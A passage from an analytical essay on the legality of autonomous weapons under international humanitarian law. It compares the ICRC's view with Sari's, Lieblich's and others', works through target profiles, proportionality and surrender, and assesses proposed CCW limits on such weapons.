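| Assessing reliability | Compares the signal with a library | Compares the image with learned features | Compares outline, clothing and movement with a profile |
| Legal characterisation | Operator approves enemy air-defence radars beforehand | Operator approves types of military vehicle beforehand | Operator can define "fighter" beforehand but cannot judge the role or conduct of someone not yet found |
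| Individuation | Matches the feature that defines the class | Matches features that stand in for the class | Matches an appearance that many civilians share |

Even clear video of an act may not show whether a person can lawfully be attacked, because that can depend on why he acted. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper dated December 2025, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he does it to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and can be attacked while he does so. If he wants to sell the weapons for his own profit, he remains protected, even though the theft would look the same on camera.

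Such a weapon would be easiest to defend if its profile were built on hostile conduct. A sensor that detected a mortar firing and directed a strike at the man operating it would detect the act that makes him a lawful target, much as the Harpy detects the radar signal. But the man is a less stable target than the radar. By the time the weapon arrives, he may be lying wounded, and a medic may be treating him.

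The ICRC says that armed forces now typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and nearly always under human supervision. The most often cited possible exception is the reported use of Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. A UN panel said the drones had a "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari notes that the panel's account does not establish how much of the target selection took place on board. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to such weapons targeting humans (Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*).

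### What can change between activation and strike

A Harpy can search for two and a half hours, according to a 2021 Brookings article that Sari cites. A radar will probably still be a lawful target by then, but many other things will not.

Suppose an army takes a baker's truck at dawn to carry soldiers to the front. While it carries them, its use makes it a military objective. At eight o'clock an operator launches a weapon with a profile for trucks of that type on that road. By nine the soldiers have climbed out and the baker is driving home. The truck still fits the profile, but attacking it would now mean attacking a civilian object. The ICRC also warns about trucks that were never military. If soldiers use converted utility trucks, a weapon programmed to target those trucks may instead target families fleeing in trucks of the same shape.

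A fighter can become protected from attack within seconds, by surrendering or being disabled by a wound, but there is no agreed gesture for surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier bending to lay down his rifle may move much like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, wave incoherently from pain or crawl towards the enemy for treatment. A weapon programmed to classify movement towards its own side as hostile would count the crawling soldier as an attacker, much as the Uruzgan drone crew treated every turn the convoy made as threatening.

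The ICRC concludes that using weapons that cannot recognise such people may amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It considers this especially likely if a force uses the weapons in swarms. ICRC (2026), a working paper for the August talks on autonomous weapons, repeats the warning.

The argument that a weapon unable to recognise surrender denies quarter is strong against a force that sends autonomous weapons to clear a position by themselves, and weaker against a single weapon used beside soldiers who can stop it. Artillery shells cannot recognise surrender either, and shelling enemy troops is not a denial of quarter, but a soldier who survives the shelling can still surrender to the infantry who follow. If a swarm goes in first and selects people one by one, a man with his hands up has nobody to surrender to.

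Facts can also change during strikes that people control. A pilot who saw soldiers board the baker's truck might not see them leave. But he can look again before he fires, and Article 57 requires him to if feasible. An operator whose weapon sends back no information has to rely on what he knew at launch.

### Proportionality and the duty to cancel

The expected civilian harm and military advantage of an attack both depend on where the target is and what surrounds it. Sari therefore argues that the proportionality rule applies only once someone or something has chosen a specific target. If a weapon chooses the target, it does so after it has been activated.

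Suppose a Harpy's search area contains five enemy radars, four in empty desert and one beside a clinic. The operator knows this but not which radar the weapon will find first. Each strike has to be proportionate, and the one beside the clinic may not be, even if the expected harm averaged over all five looks acceptable. The operator could redraw the search area to exclude the clinic, but he would have to know about it beforehand, because the Harpy's radar seeker could not detect it.

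The military advantage can change as well. If destroying any three of the radars would open a safe route for aircraft, the fourth and fifth strikes might add very little. The ICRC accepts that an attacker can count what each strike contributes to a larger operation, such as an assault on an air-defence network. If the strikes aren't part of a larger operation, the attacker has to justify each one by its own advantage.

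Attackers must cancel an attack once it "becomes apparent" that going ahead would be unlawful. The ICRC says that they must keep gathering information during an attack where feasible, and that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own. It rejects a narrow reading of "becomes apparent", under which an attacker could avoid the duty to cancel by not looking, for example by having no camera or data link.

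The Harpy does abort some attacks, but it does so because the radar has stopped emitting, and a silent enemy radar is usually still a lawful target. It would not abort if an ambulance parked beside a radar that was still emitting. The SPICE-250 comes closer to what the law requires, because its two-way link lets an operator watch the video and abort until a few seconds before impact. That works only if the link holds and someone is watching. Each rack carries four of the bombs, so a crew that released them together would have to follow four approaches at once.

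### The Red Cross argument for judging every possible strike at activation

The ICRC argues that weapons have no legal duties, so the people who use them must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot leave that to a machine. By definition, once someone activates an autonomous weapon, nobody intervenes before it strikes. The ICRC infers that people must make the legal assessment at activation, and it treats each attack as beginning then. It compares this with a treaty on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay the mine.

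Users must therefore judge every strike that could occur across the whole search area for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC says that activating a weapon meant for troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if the user knows that civilian vehicles in the area could also trigger it, or doesn't know what else could trigger it.

Users can make such a judgment only about things whose status will probably stay the same. The ICRC therefore singles out objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A hill, a hotel or a bridge can become a military objective because of its location, its use or the enemy's plans for it, and can stop being one within hours. The ICRC considers people's status even more likely to change. ICRC (2026) therefore asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict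 other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

A strength of this view is that users could not excuse a bad strike by saying they did not know what the weapon would find, because they would have had to consider that before launching it. The view also gives them a practical reason to have the weapon search a small area for a short time.

Taken literally, though, a duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful is stricter than the duty of effort in Article 57. Suppose each strike has a 2% chance of hitting an unlawful target, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake is 18% over ten strikes (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 64% over fifty. Hardly any weapon could meet a standard of no mistakes. The ICRC's references to "reasonably foreseeable" changes suggest it means something less strict, but the arithmetic supports its call to limit the number of strikes.

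Fixed criteria are also less reliable for objects that are military by nature than the argument requires. If a tank's crew opens the hatch to surrender, a weapon that recognises the hull could still kill them when they are no longer lawful targets, even though its users aimed it at an object. The problem is smaller than with a weapon aimed at people, because someone in a tank is very likely to be a soldier, but a ban on targeting people would not remove it.

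### Sari's reply

Sari argues that the ICRC overlooks individuation, the step of picking out a particular target. When the operator activates the weapon, there is no particular vehicle to check, so the operator cannot complete the duty to check the target. Anyone who says that machines may never make legal assessments must therefore accept either that every weapon that selects its own targets is unlawful, because part of the duty remains undone when a person last has control, or that a machine may lawfully carry out part of the duty.

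Some scholars, including Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, accept the conclusion that such weapons are unlawful, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari therefore thinks the ICRC should give up its categorical claim. He finds nothing in Article 57 that requires a human to carry out each step. The article specifies who is responsible but not which instruments they use. He argues that software gives effect to the presumption of civilian status if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Whether that level is acceptable is a question about the programming.

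Sari is right that nobody can check a vehicle before it has been found. The ICRC partly concedes this when it says that advance instructions are not enough and asks for supervision during the attack. But the choice Sari presents is less stark than it looks. Suppose an operator has good evidence that only enemy air-defence units use a certain signal in the search area, and that no civilians are near them. The operator has then already judged every emitter the Harpy could find, without knowing which one it will be, and the machine only has to detect the signal.

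Sari would reply that detecting the signal is part of the legal duty, and that the ICRC never explains where technical tasks end and legal ones begin. For the Harpy, they disagree mostly about what to call the matching step, since both accept that some such weapons are lawful. The disagreement matters more for the second system, because the operator cannot know beforehand that everything shaped like a self-propelled gun is one. With people, the machine would have to judge whether a gesture means surrender. Sari would allow a machine to make that judgment if it could do so well enough, while the ICRC would not allow it at all.

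He would still require people to take part if they could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. But he would let a military do without them when the delay would destroy the advantage of attacking and that loss would clearly outweigh the added protection. His argument is strongest for defences such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. An operator who stopped to examine each missile might lose the ship, and an incoming missile is very unlikely to be a civilian object.

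The same reasoning is less convincing for an attack that could wait. The ICRC has the better argument here. It holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot in itself justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. Otherwise, a military could buy a weapon too fast to supervise and then say that supervision was not feasible, much as a rich state might cut its intelligence staff and then blame poor checks on a lack of analysts.

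### Three ways to comply after activation

If some duties arise only once the weapon has found a target, its users still have to meet them. Sari describes three ways to do so, each with a drawback.

One option is for the weapon to send its images to an operator, who judges the likely harm to civilians before it fires. Sari accepts that this can work but notes that it would slow the attack. An operator who looks at a picture to count bystanders will also see whether the supposed gun is an excavator, and it would be absurd to let him object only to the bystanders. He would in effect be verifying the target himself, which makes the weapon less autonomous than it sounds. That is good for civilians, provided he has longer than the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on Lavender's suggestions. But enemy jamming could break the link, so the weapon would also need a safe response to losing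 contact.

Another option is to program the weapon to assess proportionality itself. Sari doubts that current systems can make the contextual and value-based judgments this requires. Better software might be able to, but a weapon cut off from its headquarters would still lack some of the facts it needs. For example, whether a fourth radar is still worth destroying depends on what happened to the other three and what the commander plans to do next.

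The remaining option is to make the weapon disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This needs the least sophisticated software, because the weapon never has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, but it severely limits what the weapon can do. Sari notes that avoiding all danger to civilian objects would be harder than avoiding danger to people, since a road or a power line may run past almost any target.

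Disengaging is the most promising of the three for a weapon out of contact, but it protects only the civilians whom the sensors detect. The Harpy's radar seeker detects none. A camera might detect people in a street but would miss a family asleep indoors, as the drone operators at Hasan Khel did. Users would still need other evidence, gathered before launch, that no civilians were in the area. They could plausibly have it for a stretch of open sea or a desert radar site. In an inhabited town, a weapon that disengaged at every sign of civilians would seldom fire, and when it did, the civilians might be hiding indoors.

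## Can legal judgment be written down in advance?

A weapon that holds fire whenever it detects civilians is applying a rule someone wrote before the attack. *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) argues that no such rule, however good, can lawfully replace a decision about the case at hand. Lieblich set out the argument step by step in a talk to an expert meeting in Geneva, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016).

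### Discretion as a legal duty

Lieblich starts from administrative law, which governs how officials use their power over individuals. An official with discretion must consider each case on its own facts and may not commit to an answer in advance. A housing officer who rejects everyone with unpaid rent, for example, has not considered the applicant whose bank lost the payment.

Lieblich concedes that war did not traditionally work this way. The Lieber Code, issued to US armies in 1863 by their government, treated an enemy country's citizens as part of the enemy and expected them to suffer the hardships of war. But he argues that in most wars today a state fights an armed group, often in a place where no government can protect the residents. The attacker decides their fate and may be the only party able to protect them, so its position resembles a government's. He cites the opening words of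 Article 57, which require "constant care" to spare civilians. He reads this as a duty to exercise discretion throughout an attack, from planning to the last moment before firing.

Lieblich gives two reasons for the duty. Considering people's cases individually shows them respect, and officials make better decisions over time if they can adjust to things they did not foresee. A weapon with fixed criteria provides neither benefit, because nobody has considered the person it kills as an individual and its designers finished the rules before the situation arose.

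Administrative law allows fixed rules more readily than this suggests. Lieblich cites a 1971 British case in which the company British Oxygen challenged a ministry's policy of refusing grants for items costing less than £25. The judges upheld the policy because officials had remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By analogy, a commander could set criteria beforehand as long as somebody could still notice an exceptional case and act on it. A weapon with a video link and an attentive operator might meet that condition, but one that sends nothing back would be less likely to.

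Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that people exercise discretion earlier, when they program or launch the weapon. Lieblich replies that deciding earlier is the problem. He also argues that if a commander can foresee exactly what a weapon will do, the weapon is too simple to apply the law's complex standards. But the commander may have already made the complex judgments himself, for instance by sending a Harpy only over desert where he knows that all the radars belong to the enemy. Lieblich argues that some discretion is still necessary even where there are no civilians, because a wounded or surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target.

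Lieblich limits his argument to machines that lack "metacognition", the ability to reflect on their own reasoning, and in 2016 he had pre-programmed algorithms in mind. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes militaries building large language models into command platforms to summarise intelligence and suggest courses of action. Such a model can revise an answer when it receives new facts, so it is harder to say that its designers fixed every decision beforehand. Whether this amounts to discretion in Lieblich's sense is debatable.

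### Rules that may not translate into measurements

A narrower objection is that some legal rules cannot be turned into instructions that a sensor and a program could follow. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, recorded this view from a workshop of 27 legal experts in Stockholm in November 2022. The rules that participants cited depend on phrases such as "doubt", "excessive", "direct part in hostilities" and "definite military advantage".

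The legal terms "doubt", "excessive" and "direct part in hostilities" are hard to translate into fixed criteria for different reasons. A programmer can express doubt as a number, but the law does not set that number. Judging whether civilian harm is excessive means weighing it against military advantage. The two have no common unit, so somebody has to decide how much advantage would justify a civilian death. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities can depend on why he acts. Better sensors might help with that, for example by picking up a call in which he explains his purpose. They would not help with doubt or excessiveness, because somebody has to decide where those limits lie.

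Most participants accepted that a weapon might have doubt coded into it as a fail-safe, but not as a replacement for a person's own assessment. Some thought the current limits on relying on machines were technical rather than legal, in which case better machines could remove them.

The vagueness may also be deliberate. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who suggests that imprecise terms leave room for context and expert judgment. A program that learns from examples needs a precise label for each one, such as "proportionate" or "disproportionate". Venkatasubramanian doubts that such labels can exist for deliberately imprecise rules.

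In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) expects militaries to deal with this by moving the law towards what software can measure. The present standard is what a reasonable commander would decide in good faith, but Vestner thinks it will probably shift towards statistical certainty. For instance, an armed force might decide that 80% certainty counts as the absence of doubt. He says the figure could not be lower than 50%, though Schmitt and Schauss would accept less for a valuable enough target.

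Criteria written in advance could miss the intent that helps determine whether someone is participating directly in hostilities. Vestner thinks an observer can objectively establish two of Melzer's three requirements for direct participation, harm and direct causation. The third, that the act is meant to support one side against the other, depends heavily on intent. He considers it plausible that militaries will infer participation from observable behaviour using predefined scenarios, and notes that this would resemble signature strikes. The thief in the ICRC's example, who takes weapons from a base to sell them, would then count as a participant, because only his purpose distinguishes him from one.

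Vestner does not think the change would necessarily make targeting less humane, and he expects that shared numbers could make the law clearer. A force that has to enter 80% into a program has at least made a definite choice, which outsiders could challenge if they knew about it. The signatures in the secret US directives gave outsiders much less to challenge. But Vestner also expects the measurable version to spread to attacks that involve no AI. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, Dorsey (2026) traces the reliance on numbers in targeting to the Vietnam War. She warns that depending too heavily on computer models could displace the judgment that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal.

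Vestner predicts how armed forces will apply the law, but one army's software settings do not change a treaty. A court could still ask why the thief took the weapons, regardless of the program's output.

### The case for deciding earlier

Jensen, an American law professor, goes through Article 57 clause by clause and finds no requirement that a human judge the target at the moment of attack. The article places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which he reads as covering every level of command. Several delegations complained about that phrase when states negotiated the Protocol. Switzerland feared it would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, but a large majority wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat. In Jensen's view, the law prescribes an analysis, which a machine may perform if it can do so well enough.

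He borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A targeting team that includes a lawyer approves a target, and a pilot flies an F-16 to bomb it. The pilot cannot see the target because of bad weather, has gathered no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis. The pilot relies on the team, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system.

This shows that the person who fires need not be the one who decides whether the target is lawful. However, someone on the team has still examined that particular target and found it lawful. When an autonomous weapon finds its own target, there may be no one who has examined it, and the operator is relying on a judgment about a category of targets.

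General orders are a closer comparison. A commander might order a unit to attack any military truck that crosses a certain bridge, without having seen any of them. But the soldiers at the bridge will see the trucks, and must hold fire if one arrives full of wounded men. The commander does not have to list that exception, because the soldiers should already know it. A weapon with a profile for military trucks would hold fire only if its designers had thought of the exception or its training had covered it.

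Jensen accepts that an autonomous weapon must be able to distinguish lawful targets and to cancel an attack, whether the reason to cancel comes from its own sensors or from outside. His argument is therefore good evidence that Article 57 contains no general ban, but it leaves open whether any particular weapon can do what the article requires.

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Wood argues that distinction governs attacks rather than weapons. The law requires the people using a weapon to know its limits and to use it only where those limits are acceptable. It does not require the weapon itself to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, which a rifle, for example, cannot do.

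Wood imagines an enemy command centre with five to ten civilian workers inside. The attacker could lawfully bomb the building, which would kill everyone in it. The attacker could instead send a small armed drone that recognises uniforms with high reliability and weapons with medium reliability. The drone would probably kill three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the law would require the attacker to choose the drone, since it would do less harm.

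The drone is clearly better for the civilians, but Wood's legal explanation is harder to accept. He says the attacker aims either weapon at the command centre, so a cleaner's death is incidental in both cases. But the bomb kills the cleaner because he is in the building, whereas the drone picks him out and shoots him. If soldiers searching the building shot everyone holding a mop, it would be strange to call those deaths incidental. Wood replies that a drone makes no choices and only "executes processes", so the attacker's choice is the only one to judge. By that reasoning, an attacker could classify mistakes about people as incidental harm by treating the building around them as the target. This argument would not excuse most signature strikes anyway, because a road or a village is not a military objective, and the attacker is aiming at the people.

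For wars in which fighters wear no uniforms, Wood suggests a more cautious weapon that would treat everyone as a civilian until they took part in violence, for example by aiming a rifle at friendly troops. It would not attack lookouts or people who direct mortar fire by phone, even though they may be lawful targets, because their conduct is hard to recognise. It would not use any of the signatures that Heller rejects. It could still kill a shopkeeper who fired at soldiers he mistook for robbers, because it could not detect that he was only defending himself.

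*Programmed to Obey* (2025) opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do. The law permits force against lawful targets but does not require it, so a soldier who finds an enemy conscript asleep may choose not to shoot him. Designers can build in limits stricter than the law, as Obama's policy did by requiring near certainty, but they cannot list every reason for mercy. However, people who are free to show mercy may also break the rules. Lieblich avoids relying on human nature partly because such arguments tend to cancel each other out.

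### A design that encodes the legal tests

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, set out to show that a program could in theory apply the legal tests itself. Their design has not been built, and they make no claim about whether every part of it could be.

The program lists the possible attacks, predicts their results and gives each attack a score for military advantage (MA) and another for incidental harm to civilians (IH). It then applies three tests:

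- **Proportionality:** IH divided by MA must not exceed a threshold, p.
- **Minimising harm:** the program prefers the attack with the lowest ratio of IH to MA.
- **Choice of target:** if two targets offer a similar advantage, it prefers the one that would cause less harm to civilians.

The program also checks each attack against weapons treaties and the commander's goals, and ranks those that pass by military advantage.

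Putting the treaty into formulas slightly changes what it requires. Article 57 requires attackers to minimise civilian harm when they choose their weapons, but the program minimises harm per unit of advantage. Suppose the commander needs an advantage of 10 and two attacks are both proportionate. The smaller attack has an advantage of 10 and a harm score of 6, a ratio of 0.6. The larger one has an advantage of 20 and a harm score of 10, a ratio of 0.5. The program ranks the larger attack higher, although the smaller one would achieve the goal with 40% less harm.

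The tests also rely on several things that somebody else has to settle.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| How much the attack must achieve | The commander sets minimum scores |
| How much advantage or harm a result represents | People score example results, and the program learns from them |
| The proportionality threshold, p | The paper gives no value |
| What each attack would lead to, and how likely that is | A separate part of the program makes predictions |
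| Who is a fighter and who is a civilian | An earlier step, for which the paper gives no formula |

Kwik and colleagues admit that telling combatants from civilians may be very difficult, though they expect software to manage easier tasks soon, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones. The other tests depend on telling combatants from civilians. Suppose a house holds a commander and four unknown men. Killing the commander is worth 5, killing any other fighter is worth 1, each civilian death counts as 1, and p, the highest acceptable ratio of civilian harm to military advantage, is 0.5. The arithmetic is correct either way, but the result depends on how the program classifies the four men. If it takes them for civilians, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8, and it rejects the attack. If it takes them for fighters, the harm falls to 0, the advantage rises to 9, and it allows the attack.

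The result also depends on who assigns the scores. If one person gives a civilian death twice the harm score that another does, the same attack could have a ratio of 0.3 or 0.6, and so be lawful or unlawful. A program trained on both people's scores would probably use a value somewhere in between, which nobody would have chosen as a matter of law.

Kwik and colleagues consider transparency a strength of the design. The legal tests run as explicit logic that an investigator can read, while neural networks, which are harder to inspect, can handle recognition and prediction. In the example of the house, an investigator could easily see that the attack passed with a ratio of 0. Finding out why the program classified the four men as fighters would be much harder, and that kind of classification is what went wrong in many signature strikes.

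The paper also calls for repeating the tests until the moment of firing and cancelling the attack if the assumptions behind it no longer hold. This answers part of Lieblich's objection, because the program can respond to new facts. But it can respond only to facts that its inputs record, and those may not include a man's reason for being in the house.

### What carries over from signature strikes

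Vestner's comparison with signature strikes applies to weapons that target people, but much less to a weapon like the Harpy, whose profile is close to the legal definition of its target. For weapons that target people, the effect of automation would depend on why a strike went wrong.

If a targeting criterion is invalid, a machine would repeat the error. Even a perfect record of a man's visits to a commander would not make him a lawful target. A machine would also apply the bad rule more consistently than people would. If half of all drone crews refused to fire on such evidence, the rule would lead to half as many strikes, but a machine would carry out all of them. A machine also would not question its orders. Israeli reservists asked whether Palestinians knew about the kill zone in Gaza, although this apparently did not change the order.

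A machine is more likely to improve on human judgment when the sign is valid but people misread it. It does not get tired, and developers can measure how often it mistakes other objects for rifles before anyone uses it. But it can use only what its sensors record. In Uruzgan and Kabul, children were visible on the video before the strike, and software might have detected them. It would probably not have worked out that the containers in Kabul held water, and it could not have detected the hostages in the al-Qaeda compound, because they never appeared on camera.

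Automation alone would change little where people had contrary evidence and ignored it. The Uruzgan crew received a report of children and explained it away, and they could have done the same with a computer's warning. A weapon programmed not to fire after detecting a child might have saved the passengers, but someone would have had to include that rule and decide who could override it. An air controller who was already looking for "enough to engage" might well have overridden it.

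The same is true after a strike. If the Pentagon dismissed reports of civilian harm from autonomous weapons as readily as it has dismissed such reports about air strikes, developers would rarely learn which target profiles matched civilians.

### Whether the failures count against human discretion

People made the final decision in signature strikes, so the failures may be evidence against human discretion as much as against fixed criteria. The Uruzgan strike supports this objection, because the written rules required reasonable certainty and the crew had hours to apply them. A program that held fire below a set level of certainty might have done better, unless it also mistook the same objects for rifles.

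In other cases, the problem seems to have been the rules themselves. The officials who wrote the 2008 convoy rule decided in advance that operators did not need to know who was in the convoy. The operators who killed two hostages in January 2015 may have followed their guidelines.

The objection weakens one of Lieblich's reasons more than the other. Uruzgan and Kabul are evidence against his claim that discretion leads to better decisions over time. His claim about respect for the individual does not depend on results, but that respect requires more than putting a person at the controls. The Uruzgan crew watched the passengers pray and took it as a sign that they were Taliban, without considering them as individuals.

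Human Rights Watch raises a similar problem with software that recommends targets. If officers cannot test the software's picture of a situation, they are applying the law to information that may be wrong. They may also have very little time. The promoters of ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025, said it could cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Like the ICRC, Human Rights Watch does not accept a force's self-imposed haste as an excuse for poor checks.

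People would still exercise discretion over an autonomous weapon, because they would choose the target profile, the level of certainty required and the search area. They would face many of the same pressures as a drone crew. An officer who lowers the certainty threshold to get more targets affects every later attack, while a drone crew that persuades itself that a pole is a rifle endangers one group of people.

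The record cannot show whether people or machines would make more mistakes. It contains no well-documented series of autonomous attacks on people for comparison, and it leaves out most of the cases where human judgment worked. General James Jones said that officials called off many missions, but nobody investigates a strike that did not happen. Suppose a rule permits 100 strikes, 25 of which would kill civilians by mistake, and crews using their own judgment call off 20 of those 25. Investigators would find five mistakes and might blame the crews, although a machine that only applied the rule would have made 25.

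## Proposed limits on autonomous targeting and where governments stand

Most proposals to limit autonomous weapons have gone through talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, booby-traps and other weapons. In 2023 its members asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draw up, by consensus, elements of an instrument on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a "rolling text", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The ICRC and many campaigners want stricter limits than the text contains.

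### What each limit would prevent

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes forbidding states to develop or use autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people.

Article 36, the organisation that published Moyes's paper on target profiles, also wants such a ban. A sensor can detect body heat or an outline but not legal status, so a profile of a person has to rely on proxies. Article 36 also objects that a weapon treats people as objects when it sorts them by such features and kills those who match. The ICRC adds that police might adopt these weapons and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them.

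The ban would stop a military from using "military-age male" as a target profile. It would be less effective against profiles of objects that stand in for people. A profile for white Toyota Corollas describes a car, even if the purpose is to kill the driver. The ICRC's wording might cover this, since it includes weapons "used in such a manner" that people trigger them, but a government could argue that the car triggers the weapon. Profiles for motorcycles and mobile phones would cause the same dispute.

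The ban could also cause more civilian deaths in a case like Wood's command centre. The attacker could lawfully bomb the building and kill all the civilian workers, but could not send the drone that would kill fewer. Supporters of a ban have to argue that such cases are rare compared with those in which a weapon searching for fighters kills the wrong people. That seems likely where fighters wear no uniforms, but nobody has the data to show it.

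The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. This would prevent attacks on things whose status has changed, such as the baker's truck once the soldiers have left it. Software could still mistake an excavator for a gun, and a family could be sheltering beside a correctly identified tank.

People are not objects, so this restriction would by itself keep states from using autonomous weapons against them. The separate ban would also prohibit developing autonomous weapons for use against people. Under this restriction, an autonomous weapon could lawfully attack almost nothing in a war against a group that drives ordinary pickups and meets in ordinary houses. Militaries that want to use autonomous weapons in such wars therefore have a strong reason to resist the restriction.

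**Limits on area, duration and number of strikes.** Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, states should restrict where and for how long a weapon operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself. Suppose there is one civilian vehicle resembling the target in each square kilometre, and the software mistakes 2% of these vehicles for the target. A weapon that searches 5 square kilometres will misidentify 0.1 vehicles on average, while one that searches 200 will misidentify four. A cap of two strikes would limit the weapon to two mistaken strikes, even if the developers had badly underestimated the error rate.

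The December text sets no figures, so each military would choose its own. These limits also don't improve the targeting criteria. A profile that fits farmers as well as fighters distinguishes them no better in a small area, though strikes based on it will kill fewer farmers there.

Barring autonomous weapons from places where civilians are present could do more to prevent mistakes about civilians than better software, because a weapon cannot mistake a civilian for a fighter where there are no civilians. The ICRC recommended such a limit in 2021. The December text is weaker because it asks states to keep the weapon within a "defined perimeter" to make civilian harm less likely.

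Someone still has to establish that no civilians are there, and the people watching the hostages' compound and the building in Mosul got this wrong. An army could also declare an area empty and treat anyone still there as a threat, much as Israeli soldiers described doing in Gaza's buffer zone. The exclusion protects civilians only if it depends on evidence of who is present rather than on an order to leave. It also does not protect wounded or surrendering soldiers.

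**Human supervision with power to stop.** A supervisor can notice an ambulance that a radar seeker cannot detect. If he looks away, a weapon that needs his approval for each target won't fire, but one that only gives him a veto will.

Under the December text, states should be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" build in self-destruction or a similar mechanism. Because of the "and/or", a timer that destroyed the weapon after an hour would apparently be enough, even if nobody was supervising it. Even a human supervisor may not stop an attack if they are already convinced that the target is hostile, as in Uruzgan.

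**Rules on what a target profile may contain** would deal directly with invalid criteria. They could forbid profiles based on sex, apparent age or contacts, or require developers to show that each feature is relevant to the legal test. The December text lists no forbidden features, but it calls for states to reduce unintended bias and to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. The second measure would largely resolve Sari's worry about a system that adjusts its own profile.

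Rules on targeting profiles would be difficult to enforce because militaries keep their profiles secret, and a program forbidden to use sex as a criterion may use height or gait as a proxy. Such rules also would not help when the criterion is valid but the software misreads the evidence, for example by mistaking water for explosives.

The table roughly compares the proposed limits using the four strikes that investigators reconstructed in most detail. People chose the targets in all four, so the question for each limit is whether it would have prevented the attack if an autonomous weapon had made it.

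| Limit | Datta Khel gathering | Uruzgan convoy | Compound with hostages | Car in Kabul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on targeting people | Yes | Not if the profile was for vehicles | No | Not if the profile was for cars |
| Only objects military by nature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small area, short time, few strikes | No | Perhaps, as the convoy was 12 km from the troops | No | No |
| No use where civilians are present | Yes, in a town | Only if officials treated the road as inhabited | No, as officials believed there were none | Yes, in a capital city |
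| A person able to stop it | Unlikely | Not before the first shots | No, as the hostages were out of sight | Perhaps, as a child was visible |
| No profiles based on age, sex or company | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |

Only the restriction to objects that are military by nature would clearly have prevented all four strikes. But all four were failures, so they can't show how many sound attacks the restriction would also prevent. No treaty on autonomous weapons, however strict, would have applied to the real strikes, because people chose the convoy, the car, the compound and the gathering as targets.

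### The June 2026 definition

The rolling text of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, together with any technology linked to it, can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A weapon still meets this definition if a person programs the type of target beforehand, but not if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

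The Harpy therefore falls within the definition, because its operator chooses a class of radars and the weapon finds one. A SPICE-250 ordinarily falls outside it, because the pilot assigns each bomb a target. Some weapons, such as anti-radar missiles, could fall on either side depending on how they are used. A missile fired at a known radar is outside the definition, but Sari notes that it comes closer to selecting its own target if the user lets it attack any radar of a given type in a search area.

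The exclusion dates from March 2026. Some delegations had warned that the definition might cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armed forces can already use lawfully. The exclusion addressed much of that concern, but "group of targets" is vague. Three vehicles on a screen are clearly a specific group, but a government might also count "the fighters in this village" as one and send drones to find them individually. The weapons that most resemble signature strikes would then fall outside the definition.

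Mines are usually treated separately because an older CCW protocol already regulates them. States disagree over the word "lethal". According to SIPRI, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it. Under the December text, a weapon is not excluded just because it can be used without killing anyone.

### Software that only proposes targets

A decision-support system does not apply force, so it falls outside the definition even if it uses the same proxies as an autonomous weapon. Lavender, for example, scored people and left the decision to officers. If a military connected such a list directly to armed drones, without an officer approving each name, the combination would probably be an autonomous weapon, since the June text covers components that work together.

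How much that officer has to do is unclear. The exclusion applies when people "determine" the specific target, and someone who spends 20 seconds checking that the target is a man has arguably only accepted the software's choice. If such a check is enough, a military could avoid the treaty by adding a brief human step. It would still have to follow existing law on distinction and precautions, but not any new limits on profiles or target types.

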